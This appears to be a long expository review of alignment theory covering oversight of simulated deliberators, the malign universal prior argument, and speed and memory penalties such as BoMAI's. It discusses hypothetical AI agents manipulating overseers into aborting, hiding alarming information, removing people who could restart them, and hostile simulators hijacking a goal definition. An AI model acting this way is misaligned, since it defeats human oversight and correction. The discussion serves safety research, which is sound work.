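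He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not that 10^30 would contain none. He estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people could produce 2 million. Deliberately looking for dangerous questions might make attacks 10 to 1,000 times easier to find, so a test equivalent to 10^8 random questions would be realistic. The test is weaker evidence of safety against an adversary much cleverer than the testers, because such an adversary doesn't choose questions at random.

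A group can also cause harm when every member means well. If one member works out a description of what the user wants and another works out which action best satisfies it, together they optimise for a description of the user's values that may be mistaken. Christiano thinks the members would have to understand this danger to avoid it.

### What people lose when they see only small pieces

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer in Christiano's work. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to examine as much of an input as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, but can pass other information along unread. With a set of 10^8 inputs, the overseer could see about two words at a time from a vocabulary of 10,000, and with 10^30 inputs, which Christiano considered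 unsafe, it could see about seven.

The designers could record an overseer's response to every input in the set and replace the overseer with a lookup table. This makes checking easier, but it also means low-bandwidth oversight can do only what a large enough collection of lookup tables could do. Going through 10^8 inputs at 30 seconds each would take one person about 500 years of working time, which is feasible for a simulated community with centuries available. The testers would need protection too. For example, a fresh copy could handle each input and then stop.

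Dividing a task can make people much worse at it. Christiano's example is a translator who knows French well but can't explain how. If nobody is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough subdivision the group may be reduced to using a dictionary. Images may be easier. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagreed about what an image showed and supported their claims with simpler ones, until the judge needed to look at only one pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

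Ethical judgment, like translation, seems to depend on context. Someone who reads the whole story of a broken promise may recognise a betrayal that no two-word fragment reveals. Saunders points out that low-bandwidth oversight no longer amounts to learning how people reason, because people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, including how to answer philosophical questions, and then write rules for doing it in small pieces. Designers who could do that in advance would have much less need for the researcher.

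High-bandwidth oversight preserves more of her judgment, but one corrupted overseer can pass a harmful message to the others. A compromise would be to let the deliberators read each other's work freely but strictly limit what they read from programs. This would keep most of the value of discussion, but it wouldn't stop a harmful idea that began with one of the deliberators.

### Overseers who can stop the deliberation

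In Leake's sketch, overseers one level above the simulation could either abort the computation or change its plans. The power to abort is much safer to grant, because an overseer who can only say "continue" or "abort" can't write the answer, even after a malign subprocess has corrupted them. A corrupted overseer who can change plans might be able to write it.

Overseers have an advantage over the people they watch because they can pause the simulation for a century to study one minute of it, or go back to an earlier point to see where something went wrong. But they may have to read an argument to understand it, and then it can corrupt them too. A third level could watch the overseers, but the top level will always be unsupervised. Short reports in a fixed format would reduce the overseers' exposure, as would regularly replacing the overseers with fresh copies. A malign subprocess with enough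 computing power could still simulate the overseers and look for a report they would accept.

The benefit depends on both kinds of mistake that overseers can make. If 10% of deliberations would otherwise end in hijacking, the results might be:

| Overseers | Honest answer | Hijacked answer | Abort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Catch 80% of hijackings and abort 5% of honest runs | 85.5% | 2% | 12.5% |
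| Catch no hijackings and abort 5% of honest runs | 85.5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Catch 80% of hijackings and abort 90% of honest runs | 9% | 2% | 89% |

The overseers in the last row catch most hijackings, but they also stop nearly every honest deliberation, perhaps because its conclusions seem strange to them. Hijackers produce 18% of the answers that the overseers let through, compared with 10% of answers when there are no overseers.

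The designers must also define U after an abort. They could restart the deliberation with different people or a different random seed until the overseers accept an answer. If the runs fail independently, the overseers in the second row would let a hijacker win about 2.3% of the time, and those in the last row about 18%.

Giving U a fixed value after an abort is simpler, but the outer agent may be able to influence whether the overseers abort. If an abort gave U = 0.95, an agent that could earn only 0.9 by protecting people would score higher by frightening the overseers into aborting whenever the deliberators simulated it. A value of 0 removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to hide anything that might alarm the overseers.

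A third possibility is to give the agent a fallback goal, such as switching itself off, in case of an abort. Suppose that after an abort U is 1 for switching off and 0 for anything else, while honest deliberators would give 0.5 for switching off and 0.9 for protecting people. With the overseers in the second row, and leaving hijackings aside, the agent expects about 0.55 from switching off and 0.77 from protecting people. It therefore stays on even if the computation would end in an abort, unless it can work that out. The fallback also needs a precise definition, because an agent whose goal is to remain switched off might first get rid of anyone who could turn it back on.

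The AI actually runs an insulated goal-program, so aborting it may also kill the people inside. A commenter on the cryptographic box worried that an AI could create extraordinary people in its mind and use their moral value as leverage against its guards. Overseers might likewise hesitate to stop a hijacked simulation full of innocent people. Pausing it would avoid killing them, but someone would still have to decide what to do next. If the AI has already turned everything within reach into hardware for the program, nobody may be left outside to decide.

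## How hostile simulators can exploit a simplicity prior

Most of the safeguards so far assume that H, the simplest program that reproduces the researcher's recorded brain data, is a model of her brain.

### Why the definition needs a prior

A recording is finite, so infinitely many programs reproduce it. One simulates the researcher's brain. Another stores the whole recording as a table, prints it, and then prints zeros forever. A third prints the same table and continues with somebody else's thoughts. All three output the same recorded bits and differ only in what they output next, which is the part the goal computation uses. The designers therefore need another way to choose between them, such as a simplicity prior, which favors shorter programs. A program that exploits the regularities of a brain should be much shorter than one that stores the table, which is as long as the recording.

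The universal prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)),

where the sum covers every program p that prints x on the reference machine, and L(p) is the program's length in bits. (In the standard version, no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.) To predict the next bit after 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011). If the first is three times as large, the prediction is a 75% chance of 0. The formula ignores how long a program runs.

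Christiano's H is the single shortest program, while other designs use the whole weighted mixture. The choice matters when an impostor and the honest model are close in length. If the impostor is one bit shorter, a mixture gives it two-thirds of their combined weight, while the shortest-program rule gives it all of it.

### A shortcut through another universe

Christiano warned in 2011 that the simplest description of a person might involve agents who simulate her. Such agents could also alter her surroundings to control what she does without her noticing. In 2016 he argued that hostile simulators probably make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it for an important decision. Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), with rough numbers and replies to objections.

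Xu starts with an awkward programming language in which people must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The language has Python's exec command, which runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put ordinary Python in the quotes. A program of 1,000 letters then takes a little over 1,000 characters instead of 10,000. If the language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

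Something similar could happen with a program that predicts what a person will type. It could simulate her and her surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating more doesn't always take a longer program. The Earth at a given moment probably takes more bits to describe than the laws and starting state of the universe that produced it, although a program that starts at the beginning also has to find the person. The other universe plays the same role as exec, and if it is simpler than ours, a program that simulates it may be shorter than one that simulates ours directly.

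### The attack step by step

The attack begins with a short program for a simple universe. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest version, which a friend of his thinks contains about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8 by 8 square and 2 bytes for a rule about which cell to read and how often. These add up to 14 bytes, but he settles on about 16, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern seems the least certain of these guesses. A pattern of 10 cells can grow forever, but nobody has shown that any pattern this small leads to intelligent life.

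Reasoners then evolve in this universe. Xu thinks evolution is simple enough to appear in many worlds, and creatures with goals tend to gather resources, so they may eventually control most of their universe. The program doesn't have to describe them, because they arise when it runs.

Once the inhabitants understand their physics, they may realise that their universe is simple enough to have noticeable weight in somebody's universal prior. They then need to control the output channel, the part of their universe that the program reads and prints. Xu's example is a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control the output by moving iron. That rule is too complicated to have much weight, so the inhabitants would look for simpler channels, such as cells that were on at the start,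 and might control several at once.

Next, they look for people who use the prior to make important decisions. In the researcher's case, they would simulate worlds like ours until they found the team that scanned her, then send an exact copy of her recording through their channel. After the recording ended, they would in effect control what was typed at her terminal.

Xu mentions a closely related case from Christiano, in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Few decisions matter more, so many simulators would want to influence this one, and Xu expects the resulting utility function to represent some simulated universe's values.

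Switching from good to hostile behaviour does not make the program longer, because the code describes only a universe, whose inhabitants think of the deception themselves.

### Counting the bits

The honest program has to specify our universe, the location of the recording in it, and a rule for turning that piece of matter into data. The hostile program has to specify its own universe and an output channel that the inhabitants can control. It also needs extra bits if attacks are rare. If one such universe in 1,000 contains inhabitants who attempt an attack, picking out one that does takes about 10 bits, because 2^10 is about 1,000. It likewise needs more bits if the attackers devote only a small share of their effort to this recording.

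The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison:

| What the program must specify | Honest program | Hostile program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A universe's laws and starting state | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| Where to read | 250 | 80 |
| How to turn what is there into data | 50 | 20 |
| Inhabitants who try (1 in 1,000) | none | 10 |
| This recording as their target (1 in a trillion) | none | 40 |
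| Total | 600 | 350 |

With these figures, the hostile program outweighs the honest one by a factor of 2^250, or about 10^75. Most of the difference comes from specifying the location of the brain recording. Physically, the recording is an arbitrary arrangement of matter on an unremarkable planet, so the honest program needs many bits to locate it. The simulators in the hostile program find it by looking for decisions worth influencing, and their search adds nothing to the program's length.

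Xu tries to estimate how much the simulators gain by being selective. They can ignore anyone whose reference machine makes the simulators' universe look complicated. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which he guesses are 999 in every 1,000. Together these choices let them concentrate their effort by a factor of a billion to a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

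But an honest program could use the same shortcut. It could contain a rule that searches our universe for data on which important decisions depend, instead of giving coordinates for the recording. Suppose this rule takes 60 bits and replaces the 300 bits for location and reading. The honest total falls to 360, only 10 bits above the hostile one. If we also change our guess about how often simulators attack, from one universe in 1,000 to one in a billion, the hostile total rises by 20 bits and the result reverses, with the honest program winning by about 1,000 to 1.

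Numerical estimates disagree just as widely. One sceptic put a rule of this kind at about 30 bits and the hostile route at 96, because reasoners have to evolve, guess a controllable channel that hasn't yet printed anything, decide to reproduce other people's data, and then betray whoever relies on it. Christiano thought the hostile route would take fewer bits. He argued that a program that looks for a deliberate signal should be simpler than one that looks for important decisions, since a civilisation can make its signal as conspicuous as it likes. He also noted that the sceptic's figures implied that only about one civilisation in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

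A reader of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* complained that a verbal argument can't settle whether hostile simulators can exploit the prior. Settling it would require counting how many programs below a given length contain such simulators and how many contain people who make decisions with the prior, which nobody has done, even roughly.

### Whether the simulators can reach the output

The inhabitants of a program can't see what it prints. Nothing in their universe depends on the output, so they have no evidence about which part of the universe the program reads. The same sceptic concluded that they could only guess, and that it would be irrational to make sacrifices to change their world based on a guess.

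Christiano answered that the simulators don't need to know which channel will be read. They can ignore every channel that nobody could control and use many of the others at once. He added that the honest program depends on an even less likely reading rule, because very few of the possible rules pick out a device that wasn't designed to be read this way. He supposed, for illustration, that one rule in 2^1,000 reads a particular camera on Earth, while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation might control. The numbers are arbitrary, but the comparison seems right, though limited. The simulators only need a better chance of being read than an ordinary brain scan has, and that better chance may still be tiny.

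Timing raises a similar problem, because the simplest rule starts reading at the first moment, long before anyone exists to control the output. However, the honest program also has to start late, because the researcher's brain appears billions of years after our universe begins. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a late start need not take many bits.

Simulating other universes would take a great deal of computing power that the inhabitants could use for things they value. Xu replies that they do most of this computation once and can then influence many worlds. A civilisation can also choose to attack with a probability of only 1%, which cuts the computing power it expects to use to a hundredth and loses only about 7 bits of weight in the prior.

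Xu doubts that attackers with different goals would cancel one another out, because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even if 100 universes had equal influence, each could attack with a 1% probability and expect a hundredth of the prize. Under Christiano's definition of H, attackers can't cancel one another out at all, because only one program can be the shortest and its inhabitants don't have to share control.

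### Why more data may not help

With enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best computable predictor in any computable world. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* took this as a sign that its argument was flawed. If the honest program is 600 bits long, the mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 600 times, however long the sequence. Hostile programs lose weight whenever they mispredict, so they can't keep making false predictions and stay influential. The commenter concluded that enough data before the first real question should remove the problem, although nobody can calculate how much.

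The reply was that a hostile program can predict perfectly until it reaches an important decision that nobody can check. Six hundred mistakes in a trillion weather forecasts do little harm, but one mistake is enough to do serious harm if it determines the goal of a powerful AI.

A goal computation is close to the worst case for this defence, because nobody compares H's later behaviour with the real researcher's. Random noise in the scan doesn't help, because the honest and hostile programs need the same number of bits to specify it. A longer recording could make the attack take more computing power, because the simulators would need to simulate our history more precisely. That helps only if they have limited computing power or better uses for it.

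### Whether they can reason about an uncomputable prior

No program can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever halt. In 2024 one critic argued that this undermines the attack. Because the attackers live inside a program, they can't compute M or simulate anyone who does. They can only study people who use a computable substitute, and a practical substitute would favour fast programs over ones that simulate whole universes. The attackers would therefore be able to influence only M itself, which they couldn't reason about well.

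The critic also described a loop. To see what someone learns from the prior, the attackers have to simulate a world that runs many programs, including the one they live in. Each level of simulation runs more slowly than the one above, so by the time their simulation reaches the moment when someone reads their output, that moment is already in their past and they can't change it.

One respondent compared the attacker to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signs of competence the officials will look for, and what her nine rivals will get wrong, without simulating any of them exactly. The attackers might likewise use general reasoning where exact simulation is impossible. The critic thought small errors in such reasoning could build up from level to level. No one in the discussion produced a formal model that could settle the matter.

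The objection seems weaker for a goal computation than for a working predictor. The simulators have to predict a team of scientists and a brain recording, which are ordinary events in a computable world (if ours is one). The team writes a definition that mentions the exact prior but never runs it, so the simulators don't have to trace a loop of programs within programs. The simulators can't be sure that their program is the shortest, but they may think the chance is good enough.

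Nobody can use the universal prior in practice, but this does not protect Christiano's construction, because the outer agent only has to judge which program the definition of H selects. Xu allows that the problem might not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute, and others see no great problem because nobody is building an AI that consults the prior to find out where it is. These points are more reassuring about predictors, since anyone who wants one will have to use something other than the universal prior.

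### Whether this is just a simulation argument

Another view from 2024 is that the malign-prior argument is a special case of ordinary simulation arguments. If many civilisations simulate people at important moments, anyone facing an important decision has some reason to suspect she is in a simulation, whether or not she uses the universal prior, and this suspicion may change what she does.

A comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents a story that comes close to this view. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. It easily learns how to do so, but can't explain why it is the summoned one instead of a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It concludes that simulators in a simpler universe would have chosen exactly this point of view, and it tries to please them. According to the comment, the attack needs a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence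 to work out what other universes contain, and hypotheses that directly predict the reasoner's own observations. The third requirement matters because every such hypothesis has to explain why the observations come from this particular place, and "someone chose to simulate it" is a short explanation.

If so, replacing the universal prior with another simplicity prior might not remove the danger. But the two arguments have different consequences for a goal. A person who suspects that she is in a simulation can wait for more evidence, or carry on as if she weren't. H can't do either, because the definition selects one program and uses whatever that program does next.

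### Why Cole Wyeth changed his mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Cole Wyeth reports that conversations at an agent foundations conference partly overcame his scepticism about the argument. He had been sceptical because the universal prior is supposed to be good at forming beliefs. If it gave substantial weight to the hypothesis that its data came from a simulation, then perhaps people should too, and the supposed attack would just be an unwelcome truth.

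Wyeth was persuaded by the fact that the universal prior doesn't account for the predictor being part of the world it predicts. The prior treats data from a robot's camera as no more likely in advance than data from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that its observations belong to a decision-maker. Wyeth calls the attackers' universe Adversaria and the victims' Predictoria. Adversaria simulates only decision-makers, so a program that runs it doesn't need most of those extra bits. People know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so the prior's failure to reflect this looks like a mistake that an adversary could exploit.

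Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics. Write K(X) for the length of the shortest program that produces X, and K(X | Y) for its length when Y is already available. The two hypotheses then have these lengths:

- the real Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start | laws) + K(pointer to the planet);
- a simulated Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start | laws) + K(pointer to the simulation).

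The first terms are equal, and Wei Dai thought the totals would be roughly equal too. A trillion simulations would then greatly outweigh the one real world. A participant in the later discussion denied that running a trillion simulations makes the hypothesis a trillion times as likely as running one. Pointing to one simulation among a trillion generally takes about 40 more bits than pointing to the whole group, which cancels the advantage of having more simulations unless many of them have unusually short addresses.

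Wyeth narrows the question to whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits than a pointer to our particular planet, and he isn't sure of the answer. He still has many doubts about the argument. Adversaria has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power. They must care a great deal about worlds they can never visit, and he suspects that caring about such worlds is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other attackers whom they can't fully simulate. He compares the argument to telling someone that because she was so unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, a thinking being must have made her, and she should find out what it wants. His best guess is that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

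One of his reasons is that hypotheses involving attackers lose weight over time. Whenever an important moment passes without interference, the hypotheses that predicted interference at that moment fail, and truly pivotal moments become rarer. This should reassure someone who makes predictions for centuries, but it offers the researcher little reassurance because the first pivotal moment comes when the recording ends.

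In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one participant suggested that a sensible agent would refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another answered that an agent can't simply set its beliefs aside, and that to the agent a hostile hypothesis is just a belief about how the world is. Even if agents can refuse, the definition of H can't, but the designers can refuse on its behalf when they choose the prior. They could, for example, penalise programs that take too long to run.

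## Restricted reference machines and penalties on computation

Hostile simulators would be selected as H only if their program had a lower complexity, in bits, than the honest program, and the designers choose how complexity is measured. The designers can pick a reference machine on which the honest program is short, or one that can't run the hostile program at all. They can also penalize programs for running time or memory, in addition to length.

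### What a change of machine allows

Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x on machine U. By the *invariance theorem*, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The constant is at most the length of the longer of the two interpreters that let each machine run the other's programs.

Changing the reference machine can lengthen one program and shorten another, so the constant can count twice when two programs are compared. With interpreters of 1,000 bits each, the difference in length could shift by up to 2,000 bits, which is more than the hostile program's 250-bit lead in the earlier invented example.

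The theorem puts no upper bound on c, so designers can build a universal machine on which a program of their choice is one bit long, or one whose shortest programs all predict that the Moon will vanish tomorrow. The theorem gives no reason to trust one machine over another.

### Building in physics or a brain

In that example, the honest program took 600 bits, of which 300 described our universe and 300 located and read the recording. The hostile program took 350. If the designers add a ten-bit instruction that runs our laws of physics from the correct starting state, the honest program shrinks to 310 bits, 40 fewer than the hostile program.

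Attackers can use the instruction too. A civilisation in a distant galaxy, or in our own far future, could simulate the researcher and feed the results to whoever reads its output. If the other parts of its program take as many bits as they do for the original attackers, the whole program takes only 160 bits. The instruction shortens the description of every inhabitant of our universe, but the honest program still needs bits to locate one scan on one planet.

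Designers could instead build in a general model of the human brain, so that each program only has to specify how the researcher differs from other people. That might shorten a direct model of her from 1,000,000 bits to 200,000, which is still far longer than a 350-bit program for a universe. Building in the brain model therefore doesn't help much while the machine can also run universes with such short programs.

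### Machines that are not universal

A machine that accepts only settings for a brain simulator can't run Conway's Game of Life or an interpreter for another language, so attackers couldn't evolve from a short program and would have to fit into the settings themselves. The computer T can stay universal, so the researcher keeps all her tools. This restriction hinders her much less than a limit on her computing power would.

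This restriction prevents the machine from representing anything the simulator leaves out. If the simulator gets one bit in a thousand wrong in a recording of 10^12 bits, no setting reproduces the recording, so H, defined as the simplest exact match, doesn't exist. Letting programs list their errors would fix the definition, but the list would take about 11 billion bits.

The designers could accept the closest match instead. But a simulator that omits slow hormonal changes might match an hour of recording almost perfectly and still diverge from the real person over the next twenty years. The designers would then be consulting a different person from the one they scanned, even though nobody had hijacked the computation. No amount of data can give weight to a hypothesis that a restricted machine can't express, whereas on a universal machine enough data can make up for a very low starting weight.

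A brain simulator with enough free settings could also describe a different person pretending to be the researcher. That seems a smaller danger, because the settings would have to specify both the pretender and what he knows about her. The bigger obstacle is probably neuroscience, because this approach requires most of a working brain model. Christiano defined H by a search so that nobody would need one.

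### Charging for running time

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the *speed prior* in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It is easiest to define by imagining that someone runs all programs in phases, and in phase i gives each program of length L a total of 2^(i − L) steps. Then

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × S_i(x),

where the sum covers every phase, and S_i(x) adds up 2^(−L) for each program that prints x in phase i. A program that needs t steps first succeeds in about phase L + log₂ t, so its weight is roughly 2^(−2L)/t.

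Writers on AI alignment often use a simpler weight, 2^(−L)/t, as in the forum post *exorcizing the speed prior*. A program of length L that runs for time t then has a penalty of L + log₂ t bits, so doubling its running time adds the same penalty as making it one bit longer. Schmidhuber's original formula penalizes length twice as heavily, which makes time matter relatively less.

These priors have some of the universal prior's predictive power. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a variant that can predict data from any random process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). The paper's similar result for Schmidhuber's version covers only deterministic sequences, which is a drawback if the brain scan contains noise. The new variant is computable,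 unlike the universal prior, but only in doubly exponential time.

### A simulation that costs 399 bits

Suppose that simulating our universe up to the researcher's scan takes 10^120 steps. Under the simpler formula, that adds log₂(10^120), or about 399 bits, and raises the honest program's cost from 600 bits to 999. The hostile program pays for its steps too, so the result depends on the difference between the two running times:

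| Hostile running time | Honest cost | Hostile cost | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^40 steps | 999 | 483 | hostile, by 516 bits |
| 10^120 steps | 999 | 749 | hostile, by 250 |
| 10^130 steps | 999 | 782 | hostile, by 217 |
| 10^210 steps | 999 | 1,048 | honest, by 49 |

The penalty reverses the result only if the attackers need more than 2^250 (about 10^75) times as many steps as the honest program. They have to evolve in their own universe and then simulate us from inside it, which could be very slow. But if they find a faster way to compute our history than the honest program uses, the penalty increases their lead.

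Shortcuts may greatly reduce the computation needed to simulate our physics. With known methods, an ordinary computer needs about 2^n steps to simulate a general quantum system of n two-state parts, which adds n bits to the penalty. For anything as large as a brain, that penalty would be far larger than every other number in the table, so the honest program would have to use approximations. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber considers the possibility that our universe's history is a sample from the speed prior. If so, our universe should be fairly quick to compute, but nobody knows whether it is.

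The choice of machine also matters here, since a quantum computer would need far fewer steps. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* raises a similar doubt about whether speed priors defined for Turing machines or circuits carry over to neural networks.

### A fixed price per step

A steeper penalty could rule out programs that simulate whole universes. Suppose each step adds 10^(−20) bits to a program's penalty, and the recording covers one hour of a brain that takes 10^18 steps per second to emulate. A direct model of the researcher then has a penalty of 1,000,000 bits for its length and 36 for its time. Simulating our universe adds about 10^100 bits, which rules out even the honest version of that program.

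A 350-bit program full of attackers can still beat the direct model if it finishes within about 10^26 steps, some 28,000 times the direct model's running time. In that time the attackers would have to come into existence and find out what her brain recording looks like. If they can't simulate our history to find it, their program has to contain that information, which makes it as long as the direct model plus whatever describes the attackers. This looks like a real improvement over the logarithmic penalty.

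The penalty must not be too high either. At 10^(−9) bits per step, the direct model's running time would add 3.6 trillion bits to its total. A program that merely stored the recording and printed it would total about a trillion bits, so it would be preferred, and the researcher's replacement would then type zeros forever. The designers have to choose a penalty between the values that cause these failures, and nobody will be monitoring the result to tell them whether they chose correctly.

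### Does a time penalty remove the incentive to search?

*exorcizing the speed prior* argues that a hostile mind gains nothing under a logarithmic penalty on computation. A program that needs a 40-bit answer can store it, which adds 40 bits to the program's length, or try 2^40 possibilities, which adds a 40-bit penalty. The searching program also needs code for the search, so it can't beat one that contains the answer. The argument assumes that intelligence comes only from brute-force search or from stored knowledge that shortens the search by an equivalent amount. The post calls this assumption very fake.

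A commenter gave a counterexample from linear algebra. To solve a system of equations with 1,000 unknown bits, brute force needs up to 2^1,000 attempts, and storing the solution takes 1,000 bits. Gaussian elimination has a short description and takes about a billion steps, which adds a penalty of 30 bits. If intelligence consists of methods like this, a mind can take far fewer bits to specify than the answers it finds, even with the penalty for computation included.

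*Musings on the Speed Prior* recounts a related hope from research on getting an AI to report what it knows. Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra were optimistic that a time penalty could favour a program that looks up the AI's own answer over one that works out what a human would say, because imitating a human seemed like far more work. But in the researcher's case, the honest program also has to simulate a human, so it doesn't have this advantage.

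### A penalty on memory

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) penalise memory instead. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator who types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only, so power over the outside world would come too late to help.

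But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. In one model of the world, the reward is whatever the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, so BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the memory. The two models make the same predictions as long as there has been no tampering.

To favour the safe model, Cohen and colleagues make it expensive to track the outside world during an episode. Each model has unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its prior weight w satisfies

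w ∝ β^ℓ, where 0 < β < 1.

Each cell therefore adds a penalty of log₂(1/β) bits. Suppose a hostile model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one but needs 200 more cells. At β = 0.5, the extra cells add 200 bits, so the intended model is favored by 100 bits. At β = 0.9, they add only about 30 bits, so the hostile model is favored by about 70.

The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model needs more memory than the true model if it gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world. As evidence that modelling larger systems takes more memory, the researchers report that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard. Under their assumption, the probability that BoMAI's leading model will always be safe after some episode approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

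That guarantee is hard to transfer to the researcher's room. A simulated civilisation could do its thinking between episodes, when memory use is not penalised. The proof excludes such a civilisation only because it defines an accurate model as one that stays close to the truth in all future episodes, and a model that will later deceive does not. Such a model may lose its influence only after it has deceived someone. One participant in a discussion of the draft noted that the theorem allows simulated aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times. They would need to succeed only once, because the definition of H selects a program once.

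### The objections that won prizes

In a 2019 forum post now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen presented an earlier draft and offered prizes for good comments. The draft penalised running time by reducing a model's weight by a factor of β for each step it was allowed per episode. The weight also depended on the length of the shortest program that could output a description of the model.

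Christiano won $90 for pointing out that the draft's penalty did not count the time spent writing the model down. If the intended physics needs 10^15 steps and β is 0.999, the penalty divides its weight by about e^(10^12). A rival program could compute in advance its predictions for every possible sequence of actions in the first N episodes, then write down a model that looks them up. This takes a few extra bits and avoids most of the penalty.

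According to Christiano, the penalty would start to work only when N exceeded BB(10^12), roughly the longest that a trillion-bit program can run and still halt. No computable function grows as fast as BB. Cohen conceded the point, saying he had thought about precomputation but hadn't noticed how serious a problem it was at finite times. He put the chance that hostile minds would dominate the draft's prior at about one in five, which he called very high. He then suggested penalizing the precomputation as well, and the published version replaced the prior.

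Wei Dai won $120 for the objection that, if exact physics is very slow on the reference machine, the leading model might be an alien superintelligence that has invented fast ways to predict the operator. Cohen answered that aliens who choose a prediction method, run it and later betray the user must be slower than the method alone. Wei Dai replied that the aliens could still be shorter to describe than the method. He gave the example of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence with some reason to travel, since a list of all the inventions it needs would be far longer.

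The answer depends heavily on β. If β is close enough to 1 for an extremely slow true model to win in reasonable time, a small difference in speed hardly matters, and length determines which model wins. Cohen was 75% confident that evolved life would be drastically slower than running its chosen method directly, and 97% confident that running the method inside another program would at least double the time. Doubling the time adds one bit to a logarithmic penalty, but it could be decisive under a fixed penalty per step.

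Participants also considered a reference machine on which a running program can't execute new code at full speed. Aliens who invented a better method would then have to run it slowly. One participant objected that a single bug in the program for the aliens' physics could let them run any code at full speed. The protection would therefore depend on every short program being free of such bugs, and the designers don't write those programs.

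Christiano received a further $35 for an argument about approximations. Suppose the laws of physics take 300 bits to write down, and a fast, accurate approximation takes a million. A program that contains the approximation must be at least a million bits long. Aliens can start from the 300-bit laws and work out the approximation. Cohen thought a short search procedure could do the same without a mind, since many powerful methods have short descriptions. Christiano asked for a procedure that no goal-directed reasoner would beat, and Cohen had no specific algorithm to offer.

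Cohen proposed starting with a very severe penalty and relaxing it gradually. If the penalty is too severe, BoMAI models its observations as random, which makes it useless but harmless. Wei Dai asked whether any setting was both useful and safe, and how anyone would know when to stop. The problem is harder for a goal computation, because the designers can't watch the outer agent's behaviour and adjust the definition.

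### Fixing the prior instead

In 2020 Christiano argued for a different remedy. On his view, hostile minds gain influence because picking a random program is a poor way to form beliefs. An agent that thinks carefully can do better before it sees any data, for instance by considering only hypotheses that explain why it exists and why its choices matter. If describing such an agent takes fewer bits than its better predictions save, inference about the world using the universal prior will tend to go through the agent.

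He had considered many ways to cope with a faulty prior, but was now more excited about finding one that no agent inside it could predictably beat. That would remove the source of the attackers' advantage. In the BoMAI discussion, Cohen similarly suggested that designers could themselves adjust the prior to account for the reasoner's existence. The rule from the earlier example, which replaced a 300-bit location with a 60-bit search for data that matter to important decisions, is a crude step in this direction.

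This argument also counts against restrictions and penalties. If the designers believe that the universe is real and takes a lot of computation to simulate, a 399-bit penalty for simulating it doesn't match their beliefs. Any reasoner inside the prior that runs fast enough can exploit the mismatch. A penalty therefore slows attacks but can also increase the gain from a fast one. Christiano thought finding the right prior was plausible enough to work on, but he didn't claim to have found it.

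### Cut-offs on length and time

One participant in the 2025 discussion under Wyeth's post favoured strict limits over gradual penalties. The method gives equal weight to every program of a fixed length that runs within a fixed time. Short programs still have an advantage because they appear more often. If the length is 1,000 bits, a program that needs only 600 and ignores the rest appears 2^400 times. The method's total prediction error also exceeds that of any predictor within the limits by at most an amount that depends on program length.

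A critic replied that our universe is so wasteful of computation that a time limit would usually exclude it. The winning program would then be whatever else the search found, perhaps an efficient reasoner with its own goals. The proposer didn't mind excluding our universe, since most sciences also rely on approximations, and pointed to the error bound as a protection. But like the universal prior's bound, it limits only the total error, not when the errors happen. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post showing why such a bound would exclude hostile reasoners.

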